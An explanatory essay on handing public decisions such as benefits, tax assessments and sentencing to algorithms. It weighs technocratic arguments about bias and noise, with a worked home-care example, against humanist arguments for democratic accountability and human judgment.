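# Handing public decisions to algorithms: democratic accountability and the technocratic case

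## What it means to hand a public decision to an algorithm

A public decision is one by a state body that binds people or settles what they receive, such as a benefit award, a tax assessment, a prison sentence or a regulation. Traditionally, an official such as a caseworker, inspector, judge or minister made each of these decisions, or at least signed it. Governments now leave many of them, wholly or partly, to automated systems, which are software that makes or recommends public decisions. Such software awards child benefit in the Netherlands, has guided police patrols in American cities and helps to determine what care older people in Australia receive. It works by algorithms, which are step-by-step procedures that turn inputs into an output. A state can hand over very different parts of a decision, so people who disagree about whether it should do so often have different things in mind.

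### What the state hands over

The simplest task to hand to an algorithm is applying a fixed rule. The legislature has already settled who gets what, and the software only checks the facts of a case against the conditions in the law. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) describes how Dutch child benefit works this way. When parents register a birth with their municipality, the record passes to the agency that pays the benefit. The agency's computer prepares an application, the parents check it, and in most cases (77% in 2014) the computer then decides. Officials handle the rest, either because the system has flagged a possible fraud or because the case has an international side and the database lacks the facts. The system also changes the amount when the child turns six or twelve, without anyone opening the file. Software that applies rules written by people in this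 way is called a rule-based system.

Other decisions depend on a fact that nobody yet knows, as when a police force sends patrols where it expects the next burglary. PredPol, a commercial product that dates from 2011, estimated this location from the geographic pattern of crime and drew a red box on the city map around each predicted hotspot. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Democratic Obligations and Technological Threats to Legitimacy*, report some evidence that it worked against property crime, along with the criticism that such tools recreate the biases of earlier policing. PredPol is a predictive system, one that estimates a future or hidden fact from patterns in past data. It automated the making of the rule, since a computer rather than a legislator linked a particular street to a patrol. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, point out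 that officials could apply a rule found in this way by hand.

A state can also hand over discretion, the authority to choose among lawful outcomes in light of the particular case, or even the setting of policy. This is harder. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, explain that a law with an if/then structure translates easily into code, whereas a law that only lists the interests an official must weigh does not. To automate the weighing, a designer needs a substitute for it. Barocas and his co-authors describe software that learns to reproduce people's past judgments, as in the automatic marking of essays. Another option is to give the system a goal and let it search for whatever serves that goal best. Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, object that there is no established science for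 choosing the goal, and that a single goal grossly oversimplifies a society.

Language models, programs that learn from large bodies of text to write and summarise, don't fit neatly into any of these categories. A city that receives thousands of written comments on a building plan might have a model condense them. Pournaras and colleagues describe a similar assistant for public deliberation, which summarises feedback, checks facts and detects contradictions. The summary doesn't bind officials, but if they read it instead of the comments, they know only what it includes. The model has then influenced the decision without applying a rule, predicting anything or choosing an outcome. *The Threat of Algocracy* (Danaher, 2016) uses "algocracy" as a neutral term for governance in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part in public decisions and understand them. The definition covers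 this case because it includes systems that only collect and organise the information.

In practice, agencies combine these methods. The Dutch tax administration receives about 11 million returns a year, and its computer decides some 90% of them. A set of fraud-risk rules selects the rest for review by an official, and the administration has announced that data analysis will in time replace those rules. A single return may therefore be subject to a prediction, a fixed rule and an official's discretion before the taxpayer hears anything.

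### In, on and out of the loop

To describe how much is left for the official to do, Danaher borrows terms from the debate about military drones and applies them to tax enforcement. With a human in the loop, the algorithm selects taxpayers for audit only when an official asks it to. With a human on the loop, the system constantly sorts through financial data by itself and issues recommendations, court summonses or even arrest warrants, and officials choose whether to follow them. With humans out of the loop, the system does everything, and no official has an override, the power to replace its result.

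These terms describe what an official is allowed to do, which may be more than the official is able to do. Danaher also distinguishes systems whose grounds people can put into ordinary language from systems whose grounds are too complex for that. Systems of the second kind are opaque, meaning that people cannot understand the grounds for a result even when they have access to the system. An inspector who cannot find out why the software picked one bakery's return has the formal power to overrule it but very little basis for deciding whether to do so.

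Danaher associates opacity mainly with machine learning, where the software derives its own rules from data, but it also occurs in much simpler systems. When Zouridis and his co-authors studied the software behind Dutch child benefit and income tax, they found that even IT experts could not isolate the decision rules from the rest of the administrative process. People had written all of those rules, but over many years, adding to old programs and updating only their outward appearance.

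### From the street to the system

The move towards automated decisions began long before machine learning. In 1980 Michael Lipsky used the term "street-level bureaucrats" for public employees who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion. He argued that their daily decisions effectively become state policy. Bovens and Zouridis followed what happened to such employees in two Dutch administrations.

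Officials who awarded student grants used to know most of their applicants. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and sometimes telephoned students to ask how they were getting on. They might also give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. Sometimes the head of the department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone with a car could pay for an education. In the mid-1960s the officials began using computers, at first to store information and print decisions. But automating one step meant standardising the steps before it, and by the early 1980s officials did little more than accept or reject the computer's proposals, though they were still formally responsible for the decisions. Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy. After a new Student Finance Act in 1986, staff typed in the forms, the computer decided, and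 a person assessed an application only if the student objected. From about 1996 students began to enter the data themselves, and the typists started to disappear. The result was a system-level bureaucracy, in which the central figures design and maintain software and never handle a case.

The Netherlands also automated speeding fines, and did so faster. Until 1990, a police officer could let a driver off with a warning, a prosecutor could lower the fine, and a court could hear the case if the driver still refused to pay. Under the system that followed, a camera photographs the number plate and a computer sends a fixed fine. A driver who could prove that a traffic sign was missing once had a chance of a reduction, but Bovens and Zouridis report that by 2002 the law no longer allowed one.

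This brought a real gain, because decisions made by software do not depend on whether an official sees someone arrive by car. Bovens and Zouridis cite research by Groothuis and Svensson, who found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly where expert systems fully supported them. They found most errors where the software gave only partial support and officials relied on it too heavily. Bovens and Zouridis therefore suspect that the screen-level arrangement may be the worst of the three.

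Discretion shifted to system designers, who have to decide what a vague term in a statute means before a computer can apply it. The designers of the student-grant software, for instance, made their own interpretation of the rules on travel expenses, which an administrative court later rejected. By 2020 Zouridis and his co-authors also attributed discretion to data analysts, who search an agency's records for patterns and label groups as risky. Other researchers doubt that the shift is so complete. Jorna and Wagenaar found in 2007 that front-line staff kept some discretion, which the software concealed. Ministers and senior managers also still have to approve what designers propose. Proponents of the thesis apply it only to large "decision factories" that process thousands of similar cases, not to schools or courts.

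Dutch politicians approved the amendments and IT budgets that made the change possible. According to Bovens and Zouridis, they never explicitly debated whether it was desirable.

### Legitimacy

That missing debate concerned legitimacy, which a public decision procedure must have to rightfully exercise authority over people. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) distinguishes legitimacy, which determines whether a system should have power over individuals at all, from fairness, which concerns how it should use that power. Barocas and his co-authors give the example of facial analysis. If people object that a state uses the technology to oppress them, making its error rates equal across racial groups does not answer their objection.

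Philosophers disagree about where legitimacy comes from, and Danaher sorts their answers into three. Pure instrumentalists think a procedure's legitimacy depends only on how well it achieves results such as reducing crime or increasing well-being. Pure proceduralists, who doubt that anyone can know the ideal outcome in advance, think it depends on the virtues of the procedure itself, such as whether the people affected can understand it and contribute to it. On mixed accounts, it depends on both. Danaher favours a mixed account because each pure one has odd implications. Under pure instrumentalism, a tribunal could treat witnesses cruelly whenever that made its findings more accurate. A respectful and participatory process would be legitimate under pure proceduralism even when it clearly led to bad decisions.

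Rubel and his co-authors reach a mixed view by a different argument, drawing on the philosopher Fabienne Peter. Democratic approval is not enough to make a decision legitimate, because citizens may approve something so harmful that no vote could justify it. Expertise is not enough either, because for most political decisions the evidence does not single out a best option. Peter proposes following the right answer where someone can establish it and otherwise settling citizens' conflicting claims democratically. Rubel and his co-authors object that settling a dispute by a balance of power does not by itself make the outcome legitimate.

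All of these accounts use "legitimacy" to mean that power is justified. Sociologists in the tradition of Max Weber use the word to mean that people accept that power, which they might do even if the system has no right to rule them.

### Accountability

A legitimate procedure can still produce a wrong decision, and then somebody should have to answer for it. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor, such as an official or an agency, and a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. It has three parts:

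- Information: the actor is under an obligation to tell the forum what it did, and to explain and justify it.
- Debate: the forum can question the actor about the adequacy of the information or the legitimacy of the conduct.
- Consequences: the forum can pass judgment, and the actor may suffer for it.

Bovens insists that consequences be possible, because otherwise the actor is only volunteering information. These consequences need not be formal penalties. An ombudsman often has no power to punish but can still get people redress.

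Bovens's definition of accountability is narrower than everyday usage, and it excludes two things that agencies like to offer. An agency that publishes its source code is transparent, but it is not accountable until a particular forum examines the code and demands answers. Consulting the public before a system goes live does not count either, because accountability concerns what an actor has already done. The actor must also be a person or an organisation. Software cannot resign or pay a fine, and Barocas and his co-authors warn that it tends to scatter responsibility because the decision seems to come from no one.

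### Technocrats and humanists

Technocracy is rule by those with the best technical knowledge. Modern states are already partly technocratic. Calo and Citron observe in *The Automated Administrative State* that American agencies hold enormous power because they respond expertly and nimbly to changing conditions. Political philosophers discuss a related idea, epistocracy, or rule by those who know more, which its defenders justify by the better results they expect. Neither idea requires a computer, but anyone who gives power to experts because they are more likely to be right has a reason to give it to software once the software is more likely to be right than they are. Danaher cites research in which algorithms already predicted better than human experts in certain fields.

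Much of the resistance comes from humanism, a non-religious ethical outlook. Its current statement of principles is Humanists International's *Declaration of Modern Humanism* (2022), or Amsterdam Declaration. The declaration commits humanists to reason, through which they expect to solve the world's problems, and to compassion, which together with reason makes morality possible. It also affirms the worth and dignity of every individual and supports democracy and the rule of law. Humanists International's *Luxembourg Declaration on artificial intelligence and human values* (2025) extends that support to democratic accountability for new technologies.

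None of this requires a humanist to distrust computers. The Amsterdam Declaration calls for applying science to public problems, with the reservation that "while science provides the means, human values must define the ends." A technocrat could agree with most of the declaration. Defenders of automation also claim to protect the weak. Danaher reports Tal Zarsky's argument that limiting human discretion protects minorities from officials' implicit bias, though both men accept that designers can build the same bias into the code.

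Both sides appeal to reason and evidence, and both can point to people failed by the arrangement the other side prefers. A person decided to give the Dutch student a smaller grant because she could sew, while a computer gives a driver a fixed fine even when the road sign is missing. Since both sides accept reason and evidence, it is puzzling that the evidence has not settled the dispute.

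## The technocratic case for letting algorithms decide

The technocratic case draws on two ideas older than the computer. One is that many public questions have correct answers, which people with the right knowledge can find. The other is that an official protects you by ignoring who you are.

### Saint-Simon and Weber

In 1819 the French social theorist Henri de Saint-Simon asked readers to imagine that France had suddenly lost its best scientists, engineers, bankers and craftsmen. He wrote that the country would become a body without a soul. If it lost the royal family, ministers, bishops and prefects instead, the French would grieve because they were kind, but the state would suffer no political harm. Saint-Simon concluded that administration should largely replace government, because an industrial society mostly faced practical tasks, such as building canals. People who understood those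 tasks could demonstrate what should be done, with little need to command anyone. Friedrich Engels later gave the idea its best-known form, in which the administration of things replaces the government of persons.

The German sociologist Max Weber supplied the idea of impartial office. In *Economy and Society*, published after his death in 1920, he described the modern official as someone who decides "without regard for persons". Under older forms of rule, what a subject received depended on a lord's favour. A bureaucracy came closer to its ideal the more completely it kept love, hatred and other personal feelings out of official business. For Weber, people also demanded this impersonality when they wanted equality before the law and guarantees against arbitrary treatment.

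Weber thought that impartial administration served some people better than others. He observed that people without property gain little from formal equality, because they want the state to even out their life chances. He also feared that bureaucracy would trap the people who lived under it. Today's technocrats have adopted his account of impartiality, but they are more enthusiastic about it than he was.

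### The modern argument

Defenders of automation start from the claim that some public decisions are better than others. A tax return is either correct or incorrect, and a frail person needs roughly a certain number of hours of help. Pournaras and colleagues object that judging decisions this way requires an agreed goal, which science cannot supply. Most technocrats accept this, but hold that once a legislature has set the goal, some decisions serve it better than others.

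They then argue that officials often miss the better answer. Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, list limited memory, fatigue, cognitive biases and racial prejudice among the causes, and add that groups of officials succumb to groupthink. Officials also disagree with one another. getAbstract's *You've Got a "Noise" Problem and You Don't Even Know It* describes two men without criminal records who cashed counterfeit cheques for similar amounts. One judge sentenced the first to 15 years, and another sentenced the second to 30 days. According to The Regulatory Review's *Using Algorithms in Governance* (2023), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein compares such a system to a lottery because the outcome depends partly on which judge gets the case.

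Software applies the same procedure to everyone, and outsiders can test it. A tester can change one entry in a file, such as the defendant's race, and run the program again, whereas a judge can't rehear a case while forgetting the defendant's race. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms as discrimination detectors*, argue that algorithms force their designers to be far more specific than human decision-makers usually are, which makes discrimination easier to detect if the law gives investigators what they need. The law review article *Competing Algorithms for Law* proposes that the state hold back some data that nobody has used and test its own algorithm against rivals on them.

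If all this is right, refusing to use a better system harms people. In *Robophobia*, Woods describes a bias against machine decision-makers on the roads, in courts and in hospitals, and argues that this bias will do more harm as machines improve. Delay does harm too. In The Regulatory Review's *Digital Versus Human Algorithms* (2022), Coglianese and Lai cite the American tax authority, which estimated in early 2022 that it might still have 35 million returns from the previous year to process and planned to hire up to 10,000 people to get through the paperwork. Technocrats claim that slow and erratic administration harms the poor most, because someone who lives from one benefit payment to the next cannot wait for a refund or pay an adviser to contest a mistake, as a wealthy taxpayer can.

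The argument depends heavily on the claim that algorithms outperform officials. The evidence comes from particular tasks, such as bail decisions. Sunstein (2019) reports in *Algorithms, Correcting Biases* that an algorithm predicted who would flee much better than judges did. But even if an algorithm is more accurate overall, it matters what "accurate overall" means.

### Bias, noise and ten hours of care

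The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent most of his career studying bias. He told Nesterak in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'* that he became interested in noise after finding that insurance underwriters disagreed widely about the same case without knowing it. Noise is unwanted variation between decisions on similar cases. In *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein explain the difference between bias and noise with teams of friends at a shooting arcade. A biased team's shots land close together but away from the bull's-eye, while a noisy team's shots scatter all around it.

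Statisticians combine the two in a single measure. For each decision, take the difference between the decision and the right answer, and square it. The average of these squares is the mean squared error, and it obeys a simple formula:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias is the average of the errors, and noise is their standard deviation, which measures how widely they spread around that average. Each error equals b + d, where b is the bias and d is the difference between that error and the average. Its square is b² + 2bd + d². Over all the cases d averages zero, so the middle term also averages zero, and the mean squared error is the bias squared plus the noise squared.

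Suppose 1,000 people each need 10 hours of home care a week. Officials' awards are right on average but have a standard deviation of 4 hours, so their mean squared error is 0² + 4² = 16. An automated system awards 2 hours too few on average, with a standard deviation of 1 hour. Its awards vary because people with the same need may have different files, although identical files get identical results. The system's mean squared error is 2² + 1² = 5, less than a third of the officials', even though only the system is biased.

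A manager who looked only at the totals would prefer the officials, because their awards that are too high and too low cancel out in the budget. But a person who receives 4 hours gets no help from the 16 hours that went to someone else. Squaring the errors reflects this, since squares are never negative and so can't cancel out. Squaring also gives large errors extra weight, so missing by 4 hours counts four times as much as missing by 2.

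That weighting is a choice, and the result depends on it. If the awards follow a bell curve, the two arrangements compare as follows:

| Among 1,000 people who each need 10 hours | Officials | System |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average award | 10 hours | 8 hours |
| Mean squared error | 16 | 5 |
| People more than 4 hours short | 159 | 23 |
| People who get less than they need | 500 | 977 |
| Average shortfall, counting excess awards as zero | 1.6 hours | 2.0 hours |

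The system leaves far fewer people in serious trouble than the officials do, but it gives almost everyone too few hours. Someone who thinks severe neglect is much worse than mild neglect will choose the system, while someone who only adds up the missing hours will choose the officials.

Noise can also be reduced without software. If four officials assessed each person independently and the agency used the average, the standard deviation would fall to 2 and the mean squared error to 4, slightly lower than the system's. But the agency would have to pay for four assessments per person, which few agencies could afford.

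### When everyone gets the same mistake

In this example the system takes 2,000 hours a week from people who need them. Individual officials make worse mistakes, but they err in both directions, so a person who gets a strict assessor may get a lenient one next time, while reapplying under the system changes nothing. The system's error also happens to save money, so the agency has little incentive to look for it.

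*The Algorithmic Leviathan* (Creel and Hellman, 2022) examines a related problem, in which many decision-makers reject the same person. It deals mainly with employers and lenders, and its starting point favours technocrats. Creel and Hellman argue that when a company's hiring software rejects good candidates for a meaningless reason, the rejection is unfortunate but does not wrong them, because the company owes applicants no duty to pursue its own goals efficiently. They make exceptions, for instance where the reason is race, or in criminal justice, where the stakes create a duty to be accurate.

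Creel and Hellman's assessment changes when many employers use the same software. A manager with an odd theory about good employees can deny an applicant one job, whereas software that every employer uses may shut her out of all of them. Because good data are often scarce, makers of competing products may train them on the same data, and those products may then reject the same people. Creel and Hellman cite a finding that medical systems built with deep learning, a form of machine learning, are trained disproportionately on data from patients in California, Massachusetts and New York. The exclusion can persist in software that passes the standard tests of fairness between groups, because those tests don't measure whether every system gets the same person wrong.

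The problem is worse with the state than with an employer. The state usually has no competitor, so if it wrongly refuses an applicant disability benefit, she cannot take her claim elsewhere. If the benefit, tax and housing offices all rely on the same records, one mistake may affect her dealings with all three.

Technocrats reply that a shared error is easier to find and fix. Kahneman and his co-authors note that when a shooting team is biased, anyone can predict that its next shot will land near the others, and would look for the cause. In *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, Mullainathan (2019) draws on two studies of racial discrimination. In the first, employers received nearly identical résumés under the names Jamal and Brendan. The study found discrimination on average but did not identify any one firm as responsible, and the attitudes behind it are hard to change.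 The second found bias against black patients in software that health systems use. Mullainathan and his colleagues built a prototype that would correct it, as did the manufacturer. Many health systems accepted the researchers' offer of free help in building a better version.

The care example shows why this reply is strong. Once the agency knows that the system's awards are 2 hours too low on average, it can add 2 hours to every award, which reduces the mean squared error from 5 to 1. The officials' awards are already right on average, so changing them all by the same number of hours would only increase their error.

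But the agency first has to find the bias, which is harder than finding noise. It can measure noise by giving one file to twenty officials and comparing their answers, without knowing which answer is right, but it needs the right answer to measure bias. Engstrom and Ho (2019) propose that agencies reserve a random set of cases for officials to decide by hand, as a benchmark for the software. This would work well in the example, because the average of 100 manual assessments would have a standard error of 0.4 hours, so a gap of 2 hours would stand out. But it works only because the officials in the example are right on average. If they were also 2 hours low, perhaps because both they and the system had learned from years of tight budgets, the comparison would not reveal the bias.

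Correcting an average does not help the individual whom the system misjudges. As Creel and Hellman point out, if a program could identify the people it had misclassified, it would not have misclassified them. They propose keeping several models that perform about equally well but make mistakes about different people, and picking one at random for each decision, so that nobody is shut out everywhere. This is awkward for a technocrat, because two identical applicants may get different answers, which removing noise was meant to prevent. Employers can perhaps accept this, but a benefits agency that must treat like cases alike would have more trouble defending it.

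### Real officials as the standard of comparison

Coglianese and Lai answer critics of algorithms by arguing that people, too, are complex, inscrutable and prone to bias. They treat human decision-making as itself an algorithm, which runs partly in the brain and partly through legislative, judicial and administrative procedures. Its workings are far from transparent. An official who refuses a claim, for example, may sincerely give a reason that had little to do with the refusal. So a public agency that is considering software should ask whether the software or the human process will work better, and it should judge both by what they actually do rather than demand perfection only from the software.

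Coglianese and Lai set conditions for letting an algorithm decide. The agency must be able to specify its goal precisely and measure whether the software achieves it, and it needs relevant, up-to-date data. It must then check that the system improves on existing practice. It also has to plan for accountability, take care with private contractors, and let the public take part in design and oversight. Many proposals would fail these tests. For example, a child-protection agency that cannot say exactly what outcome it wants fails the first condition, even if its caseworkers perform poorly.

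Some of Coglianese and Lai's evidence is weaker than their argument. To show that groups decide badly, they mention the Bay of Pigs invasion, the *Challenger* disaster and an estimate that about half of all organisational decisions fail. Nobody had a system that would have avoided these failures, and they are little help in judging how well a caseworker assesses a disability. People and algorithms have to be compared task by task, as Coglianese and Lai themselves recommend.

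The comparison also has to include the people and procedures around the caseworker, such as a supervisor, an appeal and perhaps a local politician who takes up a complaint. An agency that compares its software only with the caseworker's first decision may conclude that the software is better, even though the existing system would have corrected many of the caseworker's mistakes. The software should likewise be judged together with any appeals the agency keeps when it automates the first decision.

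In *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, Coglianese suggests more boldly that algorithms, because of their mathematical properties, might prove "more faithful agents of democratic institutions" than people are. Officials have their own opinions about the laws they apply, and some quietly resist the ones they dislike, whereas software is built to meet the goal its designers set. Its faithfulness to the legislature therefore depends on how well the designers translated the law. The designers of the Dutch student-grant system, for example, got the rules on travel expenses wrong.

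### Sætra's magical decision box

Coglianese and Lai want software to carry out particular tasks, while Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, considers letting it make policy. He imagines a society that discovers a box of unknown origin. People give the box goals and constraints, and it returns policies. Rigorous tests show that it far outperforms human experts, with no major errors so far, but nobody can work out how it reasons, even afterwards. Sætra asks whether the society should use it.

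Sætra's argument for letting algorithms decide has three premises. The first is that a society should judge policies by its fundamental moral values, and that the first purpose of politics is to find out what those are. The second is that it should adopt the policies that do best by this standard. The third is that artificial intelligence is better than people at finding those policies in certain areas of science, engineering and economics. Sætra assumes the third premise, without claiming that it is true yet, to test the political objections that would remain. He says that his paper is void if the premise never comes true. He cites the AI Economist, a program that designed tax policies that raised productivity and reduced inequality in a simulation, as a hint of what might be possible.

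He calls the defence "shallow" because it is incomplete until it has dealt with the objections, of which he considers five:

- People need to take part in politics to live well. Sætra answers that few of them shape policy now, and that a politics confined to basic values might be easier to join.
- People will not accept a government in which they have no part. In his technocracy they still set the goals, and they might help to design the software, as participants in a project called WeBuildAI did for a food-donation service.
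- Computers should not make decisions that affect people's wellbeing. Taken literally, Sætra replies, this would rule out the brake-assist systems in cars.
- Nobody can follow the machine's reasoning. Politicians cannot follow all their economists' reasoning either, and judge a proposal by what it is likely to achieve.
- It is unclear who answers for the results. The law could hold the producers responsible, or a human council could supervise the machine.

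The answer about brakes rebuts only a sweeping objection that few critics hold. A person can accept brake assist and still oppose software that decides who goes to jail, because the state must give anyone it jails a justification. The answer about economists is better, but Danaher had already argued that the difficulty of understanding government now is no reason to accept something harder to understand. Sætra responds that his system only has to improve on the present one, which is also the standard Coglianese and Lai apply. Neither answer meets the philosopher David Estlund's objection that knowing best does not give anyone a right to rule.

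Most of the defence rests on separating goals, which people choose, from means, which the machine chooses. Sætra concedes that technical questions are also political. The care example shows that goals and means are hard to separate. A legislature could instruct a machine to meet the needs of frail people as accurately as possible, but someone would still have to decide whether one severe shortfall is worse than several mild ones, and that decision determines who gets care.

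Sætra attaches conditions to his conclusion. People must keep democratic control of the basic values, and there must be ways to supervise the system, intervene in a crisis and scale it back. He notes that the Covid-19 pandemic disrupted many models trained on normal behaviour. Real systems, unlike the box, also come from companies, most of which seek profit. According to a later account by the University of Oslo, he thinks that people who value human involvement in politics may need to develop new and stronger defences of it.

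### The claim to humanist values

Technocrats also appeal to dignity and compassion, arguing that a state respects people's equal worth when it gives the same answer to people in the same situation. Sunstein (2022), in *Governing by Algorithm?*, says that algorithms prevent unequal treatment to the extent that they eliminate noise. The man who got 15 years for a bad cheque could reasonably feel that the court had treated him as worth less than the man who got 30 days, even if both judges had listened carefully. But applying the same rule to everyone protects their dignity only if the rule is fair, and Sunstein acknowledges that an algorithm can also perpetuate discrimination if its inputs or the outcome it predicts reflect past discrimination.

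The claim about compassion rests on numbers. An official's sympathy benefits the person in front of her, but not people with the same need whom she never meets. In the care example, 159 people out of 1,000 end up more than 4 hours short under well-meaning officials, compared with 23 under the system. A technocrat would say that a compassionate state should care about the other 136, even though no one will ever be able to name them. Sunstein says, in a remark quoted by the interview site Thought Economics, that the moral case for using an algorithm becomes very strong if lives are at stake and it reduces both bias and noise. Tasioulas, a philosopher who defends a humanistic ethics for AI, objects to treating ethics as a matter of maximising something.

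Sunstein also observes that people forgive algorithms less readily than they forgive other people. Conversable Economist's *The Benefits and Dangers of Decision Making by Algorithm* (2025) quotes his view that this is irrational for anyone who just wants the correct decision. He allows an exception for people who enjoy deciding for themselves or who value being responsible for the result. That exception suits a person choosing her own investments, but it is much harder to apply to an official who enjoys exercising judgment, because someone else is harmed if that judgment is worse. A claimant may still want a responsible person to decide her case for reasons unrelated to enjoyment, which Sunstein's exception does not cover.

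## The humanist case for keeping decisions in human hands

A woman who claims disability benefit may want a person to decide her case even if software would decide it more accurately. Humanist organisations have adopted this preference as policy, and philosophers and lawyers have offered several reasons for it. Some of these reasons would apply however good the software became, while others would apply only until it was good enough.

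### The Luxembourg Declaration

The general assembly of Humanists International adopted its declaration on AI in Luxembourg on 6 July 2025. Humanists UK drafted the text with advice from AI experts, and other member organisations amended it, according to the charity's *Humanists pass global declaration on artificial intelligence and human values* (2025). The declaration's ten principles are binding policy for the movement, whose members use such declarations when they lobby governments.

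Three of the principles bear directly on public decisions. In principle 1, Humanists International accepts that AI can assist people but insists that it must never displace their judgment, ethics or responsibility. The principle ends, "Decisions that deeply affect people's lives must always remain in human hands." In principle 3, the organization demands democratic accountability for new technologies at every level, from local communities to whole countries, and asks public bodies to acquire the expertise to keep up. It argues in principle 4 that citizens cannot take a meaningful part in democracy if the decisions affecting their lives are opaque, so it calls for transparency in both the law and the design of systems, and for ways to query and contest how the state uses those systems.

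An agency could let software decide and still meet the demands for accountability and transparency if it explained the results and heard complaints. The sentence about human hands is stricter, but its terms are vague. In the Netherlands, software usually awards child benefit without an official, and many families depend on the money. If that counts as a decision that deeply affects their lives, the Netherlands would have to bring the officials back. If "human hands" includes the legislators who wrote the rules and the managers who run the software, almost every automated decision already complies.

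Humanists took the declaration to governments in June 2026, when Liam Whitton, one of its main authors, spoke at a European Parliament seminar on health. Humanists International's *Regulating AI for public health and well-being* (2026) quotes his objection to a plan to delay part of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. The plan, which had not yet come to a final vote, would postpone the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for those in regulated products. Those rules require designers to build in human oversight. Whitton quoted the sentence about human hands and warned that under-regulated systems could become established in hospitals, where they would influence diagnosis and triage. He added that systems already in use by 2028 might never have to comply.

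The Archbishop of Canterbury initiated a House of Lords debate on AI. Humanists UK's *UK Government urged to adopt humanist AI principles* (2026) reports that Lord Cashman, a patron of the charity, told ministers "not to reinvent the wheel" and pointed them to the declaration. Lord Clement-Jones asked what the government was waiting for, since humanists, churches and AI experts all wanted regulation. Baroness Lloyd replied for the government that it was regulating according to context and strengthening existing regulators. Humanists UK then sent her the declaration.

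In Brussels, too, Whitton noticed that humanists agreed closely with Catholic, Jewish, Muslim and Buddhist speakers. Humanists UK's *Humanists helping to shape global AI regulations* (2026) reports that they all wanted a "human-centric" approach. But people can agree on that phrase and still disagree about whether a benefits agency may let software decide. The oversight rules that Whitton defended are also weaker than the sentence he quoted, because an official can oversee a system that makes every decision and intervene only when something looks wrong.

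### Tasioulas and the limits of a single scale

The declaration lists principles without arguing for them. John Tasioulas, a philosopher who directs the Institute for Ethics in AI at Oxford, tries to work out a humanistic ethics in more detail in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (2022). He opposes the view that the right act is the one that best fulfils people's preferences, which he suspects is close to a default among leading figures in AI. He objects that this view would let the Romans throw Christians to the lions if enough spectators enjoyed it. His alternative combines a plurality of values, concern for procedures as well as outcomes, and participation.

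Tasioulas uses "a plurality of values" to mean that justice, mercy, friendship and the common good cannot all be reduced to one master value. The options also cannot always be ranked on a single scale. Teaching may suit someone better than surgery, but she may still have several reasonable choices of profession, none of them better than the others.

In their work on noise, or unwanted variation in judgments, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein treat a bail decision as essentially a prediction of whether the accused will flee or reoffend. Tasioulas replies that a judge may also have to consider how serious the charge is and what detention would do to the people who depend on the accused. Two judges could weigh these considerations differently without either making a mistake, so some of what looks like noise may be acceptable variation among reasonable answers.

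The reply is a valid objection to counting every disagreement as an error, since the formula for noise and bias assumes a single right answer. But it justifies only variation within reasonable limits. If any award from 8 to 12 hours were reasonable for the people in the home-care example, about 620 of the officials' 1,000 awards would still fall outside that range. Sentences of 30 days and 15 years for similar bad cheques could not both be reasonable either. Even within reasonable limits, a judge who is harsher on Friday than on Monday because she is tired has not weighed anyone's values differently.

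Another reason Tasioulas gives for letting people choose between reasonable options is that they express and develop their characters by doing so. This is convincing when someone chooses her own career, but much less so when a judge decides how long someone else will spend in prison. Tasioulas acknowledges that in public decisions this autonomy competes with the demand to treat like cases alike, and he sees no guarantee that either will matter more.

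Tasioulas argues that procedures matter by contrasting cancer diagnosis with criminal sentencing. A patient wants the most accurate diagnosis and may not care whether it comes from a doctor or a machine. But he thinks a defendant loses something when a robot judge sentences her, even if the sentence is less biased and more consistent than a human judge's. The loss concerns reciprocity between fellow citizens, which he regards as central to the rule of law. He thinks she should also get reasons she can grasp, from someone who shares in human solidarity and can answer for the decision.

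In a later essay, *The classical key to the AI revolution* (Engelsberg Ideas), Tasioulas illustrates the point about reasons with Lex Machina, a system that predicts the outcomes of American patent cases as accurately as a top patent lawyer. It relies on facts such as the names of the judge and lawyers and the money at stake. If it were used as a judge, it might reach the right decision for reasons that have nothing to do with the law. He also argues that a merciful sentence from a machine would convey a different message from the same sentence passed by a judge who felt for the defendant. The first objection would not apply to software that reasoned from the law, but the second would apply to any machine without feelings.

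Tasioulas's contrast between diagnosis and sentencing puts him at odds with Whitton, who invoked the declaration against AI in diagnosis. It also leaves many welfare decisions unclassified. Whether a patient has a tumour is a fact that doesn't depend on who examines her, while a criminal sentence is a community's judgment on one of its members. Assessing a disability benefit claim involves both fact and judgment, because the assessor must find out what the claimant can do and then decide how much help other people owe her.

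The third element, participation, comes from Tasioulas's view that people live well by actively engaging in worthwhile pursuits. A government that put a happiness drug in the water supply would leave its citizens content but passive. In politics, taking part in decisions affirms that citizens are free and equal, so he objects when technocrats turn political questions into technical ones. His argument supports giving citizens control over automated systems more than it supports keeping caseworkers. A claimant has no more part in the decision when an official refuses her than when a computer does, unless the official gives her a hearing that the computer would not.

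### Calculation and judgment

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum made an older humanist argument in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He distinguished deciding, a computation that could eventually be programmed, from choosing, which takes judgment and canRely on emotions and other things that mathematics leaves out. According to Just Tech's summary of the same title, Weizenbaum thought that artificial intelligence might be possible, but that computers should never make important decisions because they would always lack compassion and wisdom.

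Weizenbaum also worried about people who reason as if they were computers. *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a University of St Andrews lecture slide, retells his story about scientists who wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam. They felt that a moral objection was not enough, so they suggested the widespread use of landmines instead. Weizenbaum called this kind of thinking the "imperialism of instrumental reason". Caseworkers can think this way without any software, for example when they care only about how many files they close.

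Weizenbaum's distinction would allow more automation than his conclusion suggests. With Dutch child benefit, the legislature made the choice, in his sense of the word, and the software mostly calculates, however important the money is to the family. On this view, a person is needed where the law leaves room for judgment.

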